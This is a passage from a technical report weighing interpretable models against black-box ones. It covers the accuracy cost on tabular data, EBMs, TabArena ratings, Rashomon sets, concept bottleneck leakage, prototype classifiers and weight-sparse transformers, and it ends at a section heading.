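*q<sub>t</sub>* is the share of people who make the right choice at decision *t* after the update, and *q*\* is the share who would do so if everyone knew the new error boundary. If *q*\* is 90% and *q<sub>t</sub>* is 70% at the first decision, 80% at the second and 90% from the third on, *L* is 0.3 wrong decisions per person. A smaller *L* for the group that saw the weights would support Hatherley's argument.

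Some participants should get an equally accurate update with no new errors. This would show whether people who see the weights learn where the new version fails, or just become warier of any model that has changed. The study could also vary whether people know about the update and whether the display highlights the changed weights. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another useful technique, revealing the prediction and its explanation in separate stages and recording the effect of each.

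Feedback is essential. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, and four of them also tested explanations.

The experiment might need to be large. If seeing the weights helped by only 0.09 standard deviations, the average effect of explanations in Haag's analysis, researchers would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the 5% significance level. If it helped by 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 175 per group.

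Giving both groups the same predictions isolates the effect of seeing the model, but leaves out any loss of accuracy. A follow-up should therefore compare an interpretable model with the best available black box. If the interpretable model's lower accuracy causes *a* extra wrong decisions per case, and there are *N* cases between updates, it is the better choice when

$$L_{\text{black box}} - L_{\text{interpretable}} > aN$$

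With the invented figures used earlier (4 wrong decisions prevented per update, 1 more caused per 100 cases), the two models would lead to the same number of wrong decisions if there were 400 cases between updates. An experiment would replace the assumed 4 with a measurement.

Doctors would eventually have to take part, with realistic delays before they learn what happened to their patients. Those delays might make reading the model more useful to them than to players who get instant feedback.

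## The accuracy cost on tabular data

An interpretable readmission model is worth using only if it helps the doctor avoid more mistakes than it adds by being less accurate. How many it adds depends on the data. Readmission models use tabular data, which has a row for each patient and a column for each feature. Hospitals, banks and insurers store much of their data this way.

### Measuring the cost

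The accuracy cost is the performance a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable model over the best model available. If *A* is accuracy on cases that neither model saw in training, the cost is:

$$\text{cost} = A(\text{best available model}) - A(\text{best interpretable model})$$

If the best black-box model is right for 92% of new patients and the best interpretable model for 91%, the accuracy cost is one percentage point. A study can easily get either of these percentages wrong.

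A comparison can overstate the accuracy cost by restricting the interpretable model. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compared models on 55 datasets but switched off the pairwise terms in the explainable boosting machine (EBM) to save computing time. The paper acknowledges that this may understate what an EBM can do.

A study can also handicap the black box. LightGBM is a popular form of boosted trees, which add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports ratings for it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of *d* points means an expected share of wins of

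$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

LightGBM scores 1,178 with its default settings and 1,404 when developers tune it and average several versions. At those scores, the tuned version should beat the default on about 79% of datasets. An interpretable model that matched the default LightGBM would therefore still be well behind the best boosted trees.

Averages can also mislead. If an interpretable model matches the black box on nine datasets and is 10 points less accurate on the tenth, its average loss is one point, although it didn't lose one point on any of them. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) introduces MJBoost, an interpretable method whose terms can combine more than two features, and tests it on 35 tasks. MJBoost's average error was 13.2% lower than that of tuned LightGBM, but most of that improvement came from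 a few large wins. It was significantly more accurate on only 10 tasks and less accurate on 12.

Finally, researchers can count a model as interpretable even though it is too big to read. An additive model with 30 features could have 465 terms, one for each feature and one for each of the 435 possible pairs. Smaller models may lose more accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested two versions of a method designed to keep models compact, and their average AUCs were 0.006 to 0.014 below those of the EBM and boosted trees. A developer who wants a model that doctors can study after every update should look at how much accuracy the compact version loses.

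### Evidence that the cost is small

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, which found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. Suppose that always guessing the most common outcome is right 70% of the time, and a complex model is right 90% of the time. A simple model that keeps 90% of that improvement is right 88% of the time, two points less than the complex model.

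In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She and Radin also wrote an article that year about the FICO challenge, an explainable-AI competition, and asked in its title why people use black boxes "when we don't need to".

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz side partly with Rudin against the many philosophers who think that developers have to choose between accuracy and interpretability and that the choice depends on their values. They say a trade-off exists only if developers can't fully have both and neither option is clearly better, so there is none when an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box. They argue that developers can often settle the matter without appealing to moral values, once they have specified where and why people will use the model.

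In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest direct test of additive models, comparing seven kinds with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their extensive search for good settings took 68,500 model runs, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their results. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

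The word "strict" matters because the finding rules out only the claim that black boxes are always more accurate. An additive model could still be much less accurate on a particular hospital's data. The study extends *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), which used random forests, boosted trees and a basic neural network as its black boxes. Kruschel and colleagues first posted their results in September 2024, before the strongest of today's tabular models existed.

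Other comparisons with boosted trees have found very small gaps. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* reports average AUCs on 24 real datasets of 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. If a hospital's readmission models differed by as much as LightGBM and the EBM, the EBM would put about 14 more of every 10,000 pairs of patients, one readmitted and one not, in the wrong order. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), an EBM with pairwise terms predicted claim sizes slightly better than XGBoost. The gaps in Côté and Côté's retraining study of insurance models were also small.

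*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, is a little less favourable to additive models. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, although their advantage has shrunk over time. Additive models remained competitive, particularly on small datasets. Many of the reviewed studies did not fully describe their data or the size of their neural networks, which makes it hard to tell how strong those networks were.

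### How interpretable methods compare with each other

A developer who has decided on an interpretable model still has to choose which kind. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven for yes-or-no predictions on 79. They tuned every method separately for each dataset, with at most 50 attempts, and limited decision trees to six questions in a row to keep them readable. In total, they trained models more than 700,000 times.

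For predicting numbers, there was a clear ranking:

| Rank | Methods | Where they did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EBM | Many features and few cases |
| 2 | Symbolic regression, IGANN, polynomial regression | Symbolic regression: large datasets. Polynomial regression: outcomes outside the training range |
| 3 | Decision trees, linear models, nearest neighbours | Trees: nearly linear data. Linear models: non-linear data. Nearest neighbours: many features and few cases |

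Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did relatively worse as datasets grew, and giving it more time did not help. Billa and colleagues suspect that its bias toward short formulas keeps it from capturing finer patterns. An earlier study had found that IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, could beat the EBM, but Billa and colleagues point out that that study did not let the EBM use pairwise terms.

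For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will be readmitted, the EBM performed slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, performed clearly worse. The rest performed too similarly to rank. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would perform best from features of each dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlap, but this hardly worked. The readmission model's developer would therefore have to train several kinds of model and compare them.

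The researchers also tested the models on outcomes outside the range they were trained on. For regression tasks, they trained the models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top, while decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking. This is a harsher change than most hospitals will see, but it suggests that an interpretable model that leads on familiar data may lose that lead after dataset shift.

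Some of these methods are slow to train. GOSDT, which searches for the best small decision tree instead of adding one question at a time, took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. It produced much smaller trees that were almost as accurate. The extra time hardly matters for a yearly update, but it could for a model that developers retrain every day.

Billa and colleagues tested only interpretable methods, so their results show how much accuracy a developer might lose by picking the wrong one. That loss could easily be larger than the gap between the best interpretable method and boosted trees.

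### Pretrained models and today's cost

Boosted trees were the usual choice for tabular data for years, so most estimates of the accuracy cost compare interpretable models with them. Tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on a huge number of datasets, often artificial ones, have since replaced boosted trees as the strongest models on standard benchmarks.

TabPFN, one of the best-known tabular foundation models, learned from artificial datasets how to find patterns in new tables. Given a table of past patients with known outcomes, it can predict a new patient's outcome without further training. A hospital could update its predictions by replacing the table of past patients, but the network that processes the table is a black box, with 220 million parameters in the latest version, TabPFN-3.5.

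The EBM already trailed LightGBM in *TabArena* (2025), with a rating of 1,292 after tuning and averaging, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM. At that gap, LightGBM should beat it on about 80% of datasets. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several, scored 1,236.

These ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much. TabArena also reports "improvability", the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the developer switched to the best model for each dataset. In 2025, it was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. If these averages came from a single dataset, the EBM's error would be about 7% higher than LightGBM's.

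More recent TabArena results from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, cover 99 methods. The table shows five of them.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |

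LightGBM's improvability has roughly doubled since 2025, because the best models have improved. Comparisons with boosted trees therefore understate how much less accurate interpretable models are than the best models today. If the EBM's error is still about 7% higher than LightGBM's, LimiX-2's error is about 20% lower than the EBM's. If an EBM were wrong for 10% of patients, LimiX-2 would then be wrong for about 8%, and LightGBM for about 9.3%. This is a rough guide, because TabArena mixes yes-or-no predictions with predictions of numbers, and its error is not always the share of wrong answers.

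In other studies, pretrained models also outperform boosted trees by a few points. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score on 49 datasets was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047.

The lead may be smaller or absent on hospital data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC and eICU. XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, while TabPFN-3, the version before the current one, scored 0.792 and 0.759. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on some smaller medical datasets.

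Benchmarks also tend to test models on randomly chosen cases, whereas a hospital uses past patients to predict outcomes for future ones. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes datasets where the test cases come from a later period or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 was the best model overall in its comparison, but that carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better on both these kinds of data. This was partly because these datasets tend to be large. On those with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives.

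BeyondArena also shows how much the cost depends on the interpretable model. In Cheng and colleagues' results for predicting numbers, the improvability of tuned linear models was 24.5%, compared with 7.9% for LightGBM. For classification, it was 31.0% compared with 21.6%. Linear models still did very well on some datasets. Their average rank across the benchmark was 31.0 out of 41 methods, slightly worse than 29.2 for random forests, which average many decision trees. But their harmonic mean rank, which gives more weight to finishes near the top, was 18.5, better than the random forests' 23.2. A developer who rejected linear models because of their average rank would miss the datasets where they are good enough.

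Researchers are also trying to make the new models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, this performed about as well as existing pretrained models. A doctor could see which past patients a prediction was based on, but not why the network treated them as similar. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, built neural networks that produce a separate linear model for each case. Neither approach gives the doctor one set of curves to compare before and after an update.

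### Why the cost can be near zero

There are often many different models that predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If *F* is the class, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, and *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, then for a margin ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

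The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Bertsimas and colleagues chose their slowly changing models from sets like this.

The accuracy cost is at most ε if at least one model in the Rashomon set is interpretable. Semenova, Rudin and colleagues have argued that this is likely when the set is large. One version of their argument assumes that every model in the class is within some distance δ of a simple one, and that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some model *m* along with every model within δ of it. The simple model closest to *m* must then be in the Rashomon set too.

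The argument depends largely on the first assumption. Simple models may be spread throughout a class of fairly smooth functions, because a tree or an additive model can approximate most of them. But if the outcome depends on a complicated combination of features, there may be no simple model close to the best one. A developer usually can't check the assumption directly and has to train some simple models to find out.

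Noisy outcomes help to make the Rashomon set large. Suppose a model predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted, and chance reverses the expected outcome for a fraction ρ of them, whatever their features. A model that would have been right with probability *A* without this noise is now right with probability

$$(1-\rho)A + \rho(1-A) = \rho + (1-2\rho)A$$

If chance reverses a fraction ρ of outcomes, the difference in accuracy between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. When ρ is 30%, for example, a difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 2. More models then fall within a given margin of the best one, and a simple model is more likely to be among them. Many high-stakes outcomes depend partly on chance. Whether a patient returns to hospital, for instance, can depend on a fall or an infection that nobody could have predicted.

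A small measured difference in accuracy is less reassuring when the noise comes from badly recorded outcomes. If the noise comes from the unpredictability of patients' lives, the black box really is only 2 points better at predicting what happens to them. But if it comes from bad records, such as missing readmissions to other hospitals, the black box could actually be 5 points better while the test data show a difference of only 2.

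A restricted model can be more accurate than a flexible one when data are limited, because a flexible model can more easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. Suppose an additive model loses 1 point of accuracy because of its restricted form and 2 because of limited data, while a black box loses none because of its form but 4 because of limited data. The additive model is then more accurate by 1 point. If 100 times as much data cuts the losses from limited data to a tenth, the additive model loses 1.2 points in total and the black box loses 0.4, so the black box is more accurate by 0.8 points.

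This fits the systematic review's finding that neural networks did better on larger datasets. It also means that the accuracy gap between interpretable and other models can grow as a hospital retrains its models on more records, so developers should remeasure it periodically. Pretrained models weaken the advantage of simple models on small datasets, because they have already learned which patterns are likely. In Prior Labs' results for the 36 smallest TabArena datasets, TabPFN-3.5's rating is 424 points above LightGBM's, so it should beat LightGBM about 92% of the time.

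A large Rashomon set makes an accurate interpretable model easier to find, but it can also make updates harder to follow, because slightly different data can lead to a very different model with much the same accuracy. Developers may therefore have to work hardest to keep successive versions alike on datasets where interpretable models lose the least accuracy.

### When restriction costs accuracy

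No amount of data will help if an interpretable model cannot represent the pattern. Suppose an outcome depends on three features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1 and independent of the others, and the answer is their product:

$$y = x_1x_2x_3$$

The answer is "yes" (+1) when an even number of the features are −1, and "no" (−1) otherwise. Knowing any two features says nothing about the answer, since the third is equally likely to make it "yes" or "no". For any term *f* that uses only the first two features, the average of the term times the answer is:

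$$E[f(x_1,x_2)\,x_1x_2x_3] = E[f(x_1,x_2)\,x_1x_2]\cdot E[x_3] = 0$$

The same is true of every other term with one or two features, and so of any sum of such terms. Whatever curves and pairwise terms an additive model has, its average score for the "yes" cases must equal its average score for the "no" cases. Even with unlimited data, the model minimizes its expected logarithmic loss by predicting 50% for everyone, whereas a black box can learn to be right every time.

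A decision tree can also be right every time. It needs only three questions in a row and eight final groups, so a doctor could read it. The standard way of building trees would struggle to find this tree, because no single question helps separate "yes" from "no" on its own. A method like GOSDT, which searches for the best whole tree, could find it. The loss of accuracy in this example comes from choosing the wrong kind of interpretable model.

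Few medical outcomes behave like this. A more realistic example is three drugs that are dangerous mainly in combination. Suppose an additive model has an intercept of −5 and adds 2 for each pair of drugs the patient takes. A patient on one drug or none has a predicted risk of 0.7%. Two drugs make one pair, and the risk is 4.7%. Three drugs make three pairs, which add 6, so the risk is 73%. The model captures most of the danger without a term for all three drugs together.

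Still, additive models do lose accuracy on some real data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. In the MJBoost study, the EBM lost the most accuracy on tasks where several inputs act jointly, such as predicting the state of a ship's propulsion system or the movement of a robot arm. Across all 35 tasks, its average error was about 22% higher than tuned LightGBM's, a much larger gap than in the insurance studies.

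MJBoost avoided much of this loss by allowing terms with more than two features. It was more accurate than the EBM on 21 tasks and less accurate on 2, though some of the tasks overlapped with data the researchers had used to develop it. These larger terms might give the doctor a more accurate model but make its updates harder to follow.

### How much better people must use the model

Losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong predictions in 10,000 cases. It usually adds fewer wrong decisions than that, because the doctor using the model catches some of the mistakes.

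Suppose that each case needs a yes-or-no decision, and that the model is right with probability *p*. The doctor accepts a share *s* of its wrong advice and overrides a share *r* of its correct advice. The share of wrong decisions is then:

$$(1-p)s + pr$$

In an invented example, a black box is right 90% of the time, and a doctor accepts 80% of its wrong advice and overrides 5% of its correct advice. In 10,000 cases, she makes 800 wrong decisions by accepting wrong advice and 450 by overriding correct advice, for a total of 1,250. If she treats an interpretable model that is right 89% of the time in the same way, she makes 1,325, so the one-point drop in accuracy adds 75 wrong decisions.

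To make up for this, she has to use the interpretable model better. If *g* is the accuracy cost and *p* is now the interpretable model's accuracy, the share of wrong advice she accepts must fall by

$$\frac{g(s-r)}{1-p}$$

In the example, this is 0.01 × 0.75/0.11, or about 7 percentage points. She has to either catch about 27% of the interpretable model's mistakes instead of 20%, or override about 4.2% of its correct advice instead of 5%.

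The table repeats the calculation for different gaps and for a black box that is right 98% of the time.

| Accuracy cost | Extra wrong decisions in 10,000 cases | Mistakes the doctor must catch if the black box is right 90% of the time | Mistakes the doctor must catch if the black box is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7.5 | 21% | 24% |
| 1 point | 75 | 27% | 45% |
| 3 points | 225 | 37% | 65% |

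The same loss of accuracy is harder to make up for when the models are very good. An interpretable model that is right 97% of the time makes only 300 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so the doctor has few to catch, but that is still 50% more than the 200 made by a black box that is right 98% of the time.

The doctor would need to improve only slightly to make up for a gap of 0.1 points, but there is not much evidence that she would improve enough to make up for a gap of 1 point or more. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights never made people significantly better at correcting its errors, and sometimes made them worse. The calculation also counts all wrong decisions equally. If missing a sick patient is much worse than treating a healthy one, a developer should compare how many mistakes of each kind the two models lead to.

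The improvement may also last only while the doctor adjusts to an update. In the earlier invented example, it prevented 4 wrong decisions per update. Losing 1 point of accuracy adds 0.75 wrong decisions per 100 cases, so the improvement makes up for the loss only if the hospital updates the model at least once every 533 cases. For a hospital with 10,000 cases a year, that is about 19 updates a year. If the loss were 0.1 points, two updates a year would be enough, but if it were 3 points, the hospital would need more than one a week.

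## The accuracy cost for images and language

An additive model can draw a curve for each column in a hospital's table, and a doctor can understand the curves because columns such as age and number of admissions are already familiar. A pixel in an X-ray records only the brightness of one point. If the patient shifts by a few millimetres, nearly every pixel changes, although the diagnosis does not. A developer could fit an additive model with one curve per pixel, but a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from reading the curves.

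Text has a similar problem. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and what a token implies depends on the tokens around it. For example, "positive" is good news in "a positive response to treatment" but bad news in "tested positive for sepsis".

A readable model of images or text therefore has to find larger parts that mean something to people, such as a bone spur or a topic, and then combine them in a way people can follow. Usually only a neural network can find these parts. The model can lose accuracy if the network finds the wrong parts or if the parts leave out something important. An update can change both how the network recognizes the parts and how much each part counts.

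### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The idea is an old one that lost favour when ordinary neural networks overtook it in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks. For an image *x*, the model computes

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

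where *g* is a neural network that gives each concept a score, and *f* turns the scores into a prediction.

In one test, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist can see which concepts the model found. If it mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the score for bone spurs and see the grade change.

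Developers need training images with labels for the concepts as well as the answers. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts, and *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Sequential training teaches *f* from *g*'s predictions instead, so *f* can adapt to *g*'s mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

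where λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts counts.

The table compares these models with ordinary networks on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray error is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
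| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so the list contains most of what determines it. On the bird photos, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than the best ordinary network's. It got only about 3% of the attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that is three or four mistakes per photo.

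Koh and colleagues built both their bottleneck models and their standard models on image networks from the mid-2010s. Their results show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy when everything else is equal, but a bottleneck model from 2020 would be further behind today's best image models. A developer would need to repeat the comparison with a current network to measure the reduction there.

The X-ray model was also less readable than the bird model, because its second step was a small neural network. The bird model's second step was linear, so a developer could print the weight of every attribute before and after an update.

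### When the list leaves something out

A bottleneck model has to give the same answer for all images with the same concept values. If the scores contain only what their names say, its accuracy cannot exceed

$$A_{\max} = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of images with concept values *c*, and *P*(*y* | *c*) is the share of those images for which *y* is the right answer.

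Suppose 100 X-rays have identical concept values, but 70 of the patients need surgery and 30 do not. The model can be right about at most 70 of them. An ordinary network might get all 100 right from the texture of the bone, if texture distinguishes the two groups but is not on the list of concepts. More training data won't raise the model's limit. The developer could add texture to the list, but someone would have to notice that it matters, name it and label thousands of images.

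Many developers instead add a side channel, which passes information from the image to the final step without going through the concepts. The prediction becomes *f*(*ĉ*, *ψ*(*x*)), where *ψ*(*x*) is any other information the network learns to use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing these channels can substantially reduce accuracy.

The side channel restores accuracy by using unnamed information, which makes updates harder to follow. Suppose a bone spur adds 0.8 to the severity score in the old version but only 0.3 in the new one. Without a side channel, the radiologist can look for the difference among the other named concepts. With one, the new version may weigh bone spurs as heavily as before, but partly through the side channel. Correcting the bone-spur score would then have less effect than she expects.

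### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A model with no side channel can still pass on unnamed information through its concept scores, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that identifies men encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

This is possible because a score is a number with many digits. A radiologist would read bone-spur scores of 0.91 and 0.93 both as "almost certainly present", but *f* can treat them differently. Joint training rewards *g* for using such differences to pass on any information that helps *f* predict the answer.

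*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* distinguishes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept contains extra information about another concept. For instance, the bone-spur score might reveal more about joint narrowing than the actual presence of a bone spur does.

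Leakage may explain part of the joint model's advantage on the bird photos. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 there, so training put far more weight on naming the species than on getting the attributes right. The joint model's error rate in naming species was 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequential model's, and it predicted the attributes no less accurately. So accurate concepts don't rule out leakage, and because leakage tends to improve the final answer, it won't show up as a drop in performance either.

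Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final step reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Concept embedding models, which describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, are meant to recover lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that they tend to leak more.

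Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test and a second one, which replaces the model's scores with the true concepts to see whether accuracy drops. A popular kind of bottleneck model that needs no human concept labels showed strong leakage. The paper's own model, which accounts for how concepts occur together, showed no sign of leakage.

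A retrained bottleneck model keeps the same concept names, because people chose them, but the information in its scores may still change. The radiologist could see "bone spur: 0.9" before and after an update, even though only the new score depends partly on which scanner took the image. To check for this, a developer could run both versions on the same labelled X-rays, compare their scores concept by concept, and repeat the leakage tests. Independent training reduces this risk, because *g* is trained without the final answers and so isn't pushed to encode clues about them. On the bird task, though, the independent model's error rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than the joint model's.

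### Prototypes

Some image classifiers learn a set of typical image parts, or prototypes, instead of using a list of concepts. They classify a new image by how closely its patches resemble these prototypes. A birdwatcher might see that the model classified a bird as a certain species because its wing looks like a wing in one of the training photos.

*ProtoSolo* (2025) lists the accuracy of several such methods on the bird photos that Koh and colleagues used. The early and influential ProtoPNet identified 79.2% of the birds, and most of its successors identified between 82% and 84%. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network identified 82.5%. This suggests a gap of about three points for ProtoPNet and little or none for its successors, but the comparison is rough because the studies did not all use the same underlying network.

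The accuracy gap can be much larger in other cases. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) tests a model that classifies documents by comparing them with prototypes, and finds it less accurate than ordinary text classifiers. The loss came from the prototype comparison, which is the step that makes the model readable. When the researchers replaced only that step with an ordinary final layer, accuracy rose to about 62%, level with the ordinary classifiers.

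People do not find every prototype meaningful. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated the prototypes that ProtoPNet had learned from medical images. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones. One radiologist's opinion is limited evidence, though it makes sense that it is harder to show that nothing is wrong with a patch of an image. *OPAL* (2026) reports that prototypes generally focused on meaningful regions when there were up to five per class, but a few focused on the background when there were ten.

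*Tell me why* (2025) examined 50 images for each prototype and found that, on average, 86% of them showed the same kind of thing, such as a bird's breast. One prototype responded to text in the photos, such as a photographer's signature, and a developer would want to know that. The study did not test whether seeing prototypes helped anyone judge a prediction.

Using meaningful prototypes may also reduce accuracy somewhat. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compares two ways of learning prototypes from electrocardiograms. Evaluators preferred the prototypes from a model that first learned general patterns from recordings without diagnoses, but that model predicted slightly less well than one trained directly on the diagnoses.

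Prototypes are harder than concepts to match across updates, because they have no names and a retrained model may learn different ones. A developer could run both versions on the same images and pair the prototypes that respond to the same patches, much as Bertsimas and Digalakis pair the paths of two decision trees. Even a good match could mislead, because two matched prototypes might both respond to a bird's wing, one because of its colour and the other because of its shape.

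### Language models with most connections removed

Researchers have tried several ways to build readable language models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups them under five design principles, including tying a model's internal parts to human concepts and making its computations sparse.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried the second of these in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write Python code. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. To make theirs sparse, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest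 models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then measured how much of a model it takes to do a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is its number of nonzero weights.

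The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it was, and a later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model sets the number of closing brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Users would hope to predict mistakes this way after an update to a readable model, but experts needed about a day to understand each circuit, and they had picked tasks that looked simple.

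Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took a day to train, a sparse one would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware, and every full retraining would take that long again. Part of the reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they can't skip much work when a sparse model's zeros are scattered.

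For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

Small circuits for 20 tasks do not make the whole model readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied when individual weights matter. They removed a weight, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common.

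To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied. For example, if removing the weight raised the model's loss by 0.010, and restoring it in the described places brought the loss back to within 0.002 of the original, the description accounted for 80% of the weight's effect. A description passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

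In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that passed the strictest test, which required it to hold up on new text. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short, reliable description. The descriptions that passed also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

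The training method doesn't fix where a circuit will appear. After retraining, a different neuron might detect quotation marks, or several might detect them together. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, matching about as closely as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so a developer would still have to find the circuits in each version and work out which ones correspond.

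### A larger language model with named concepts

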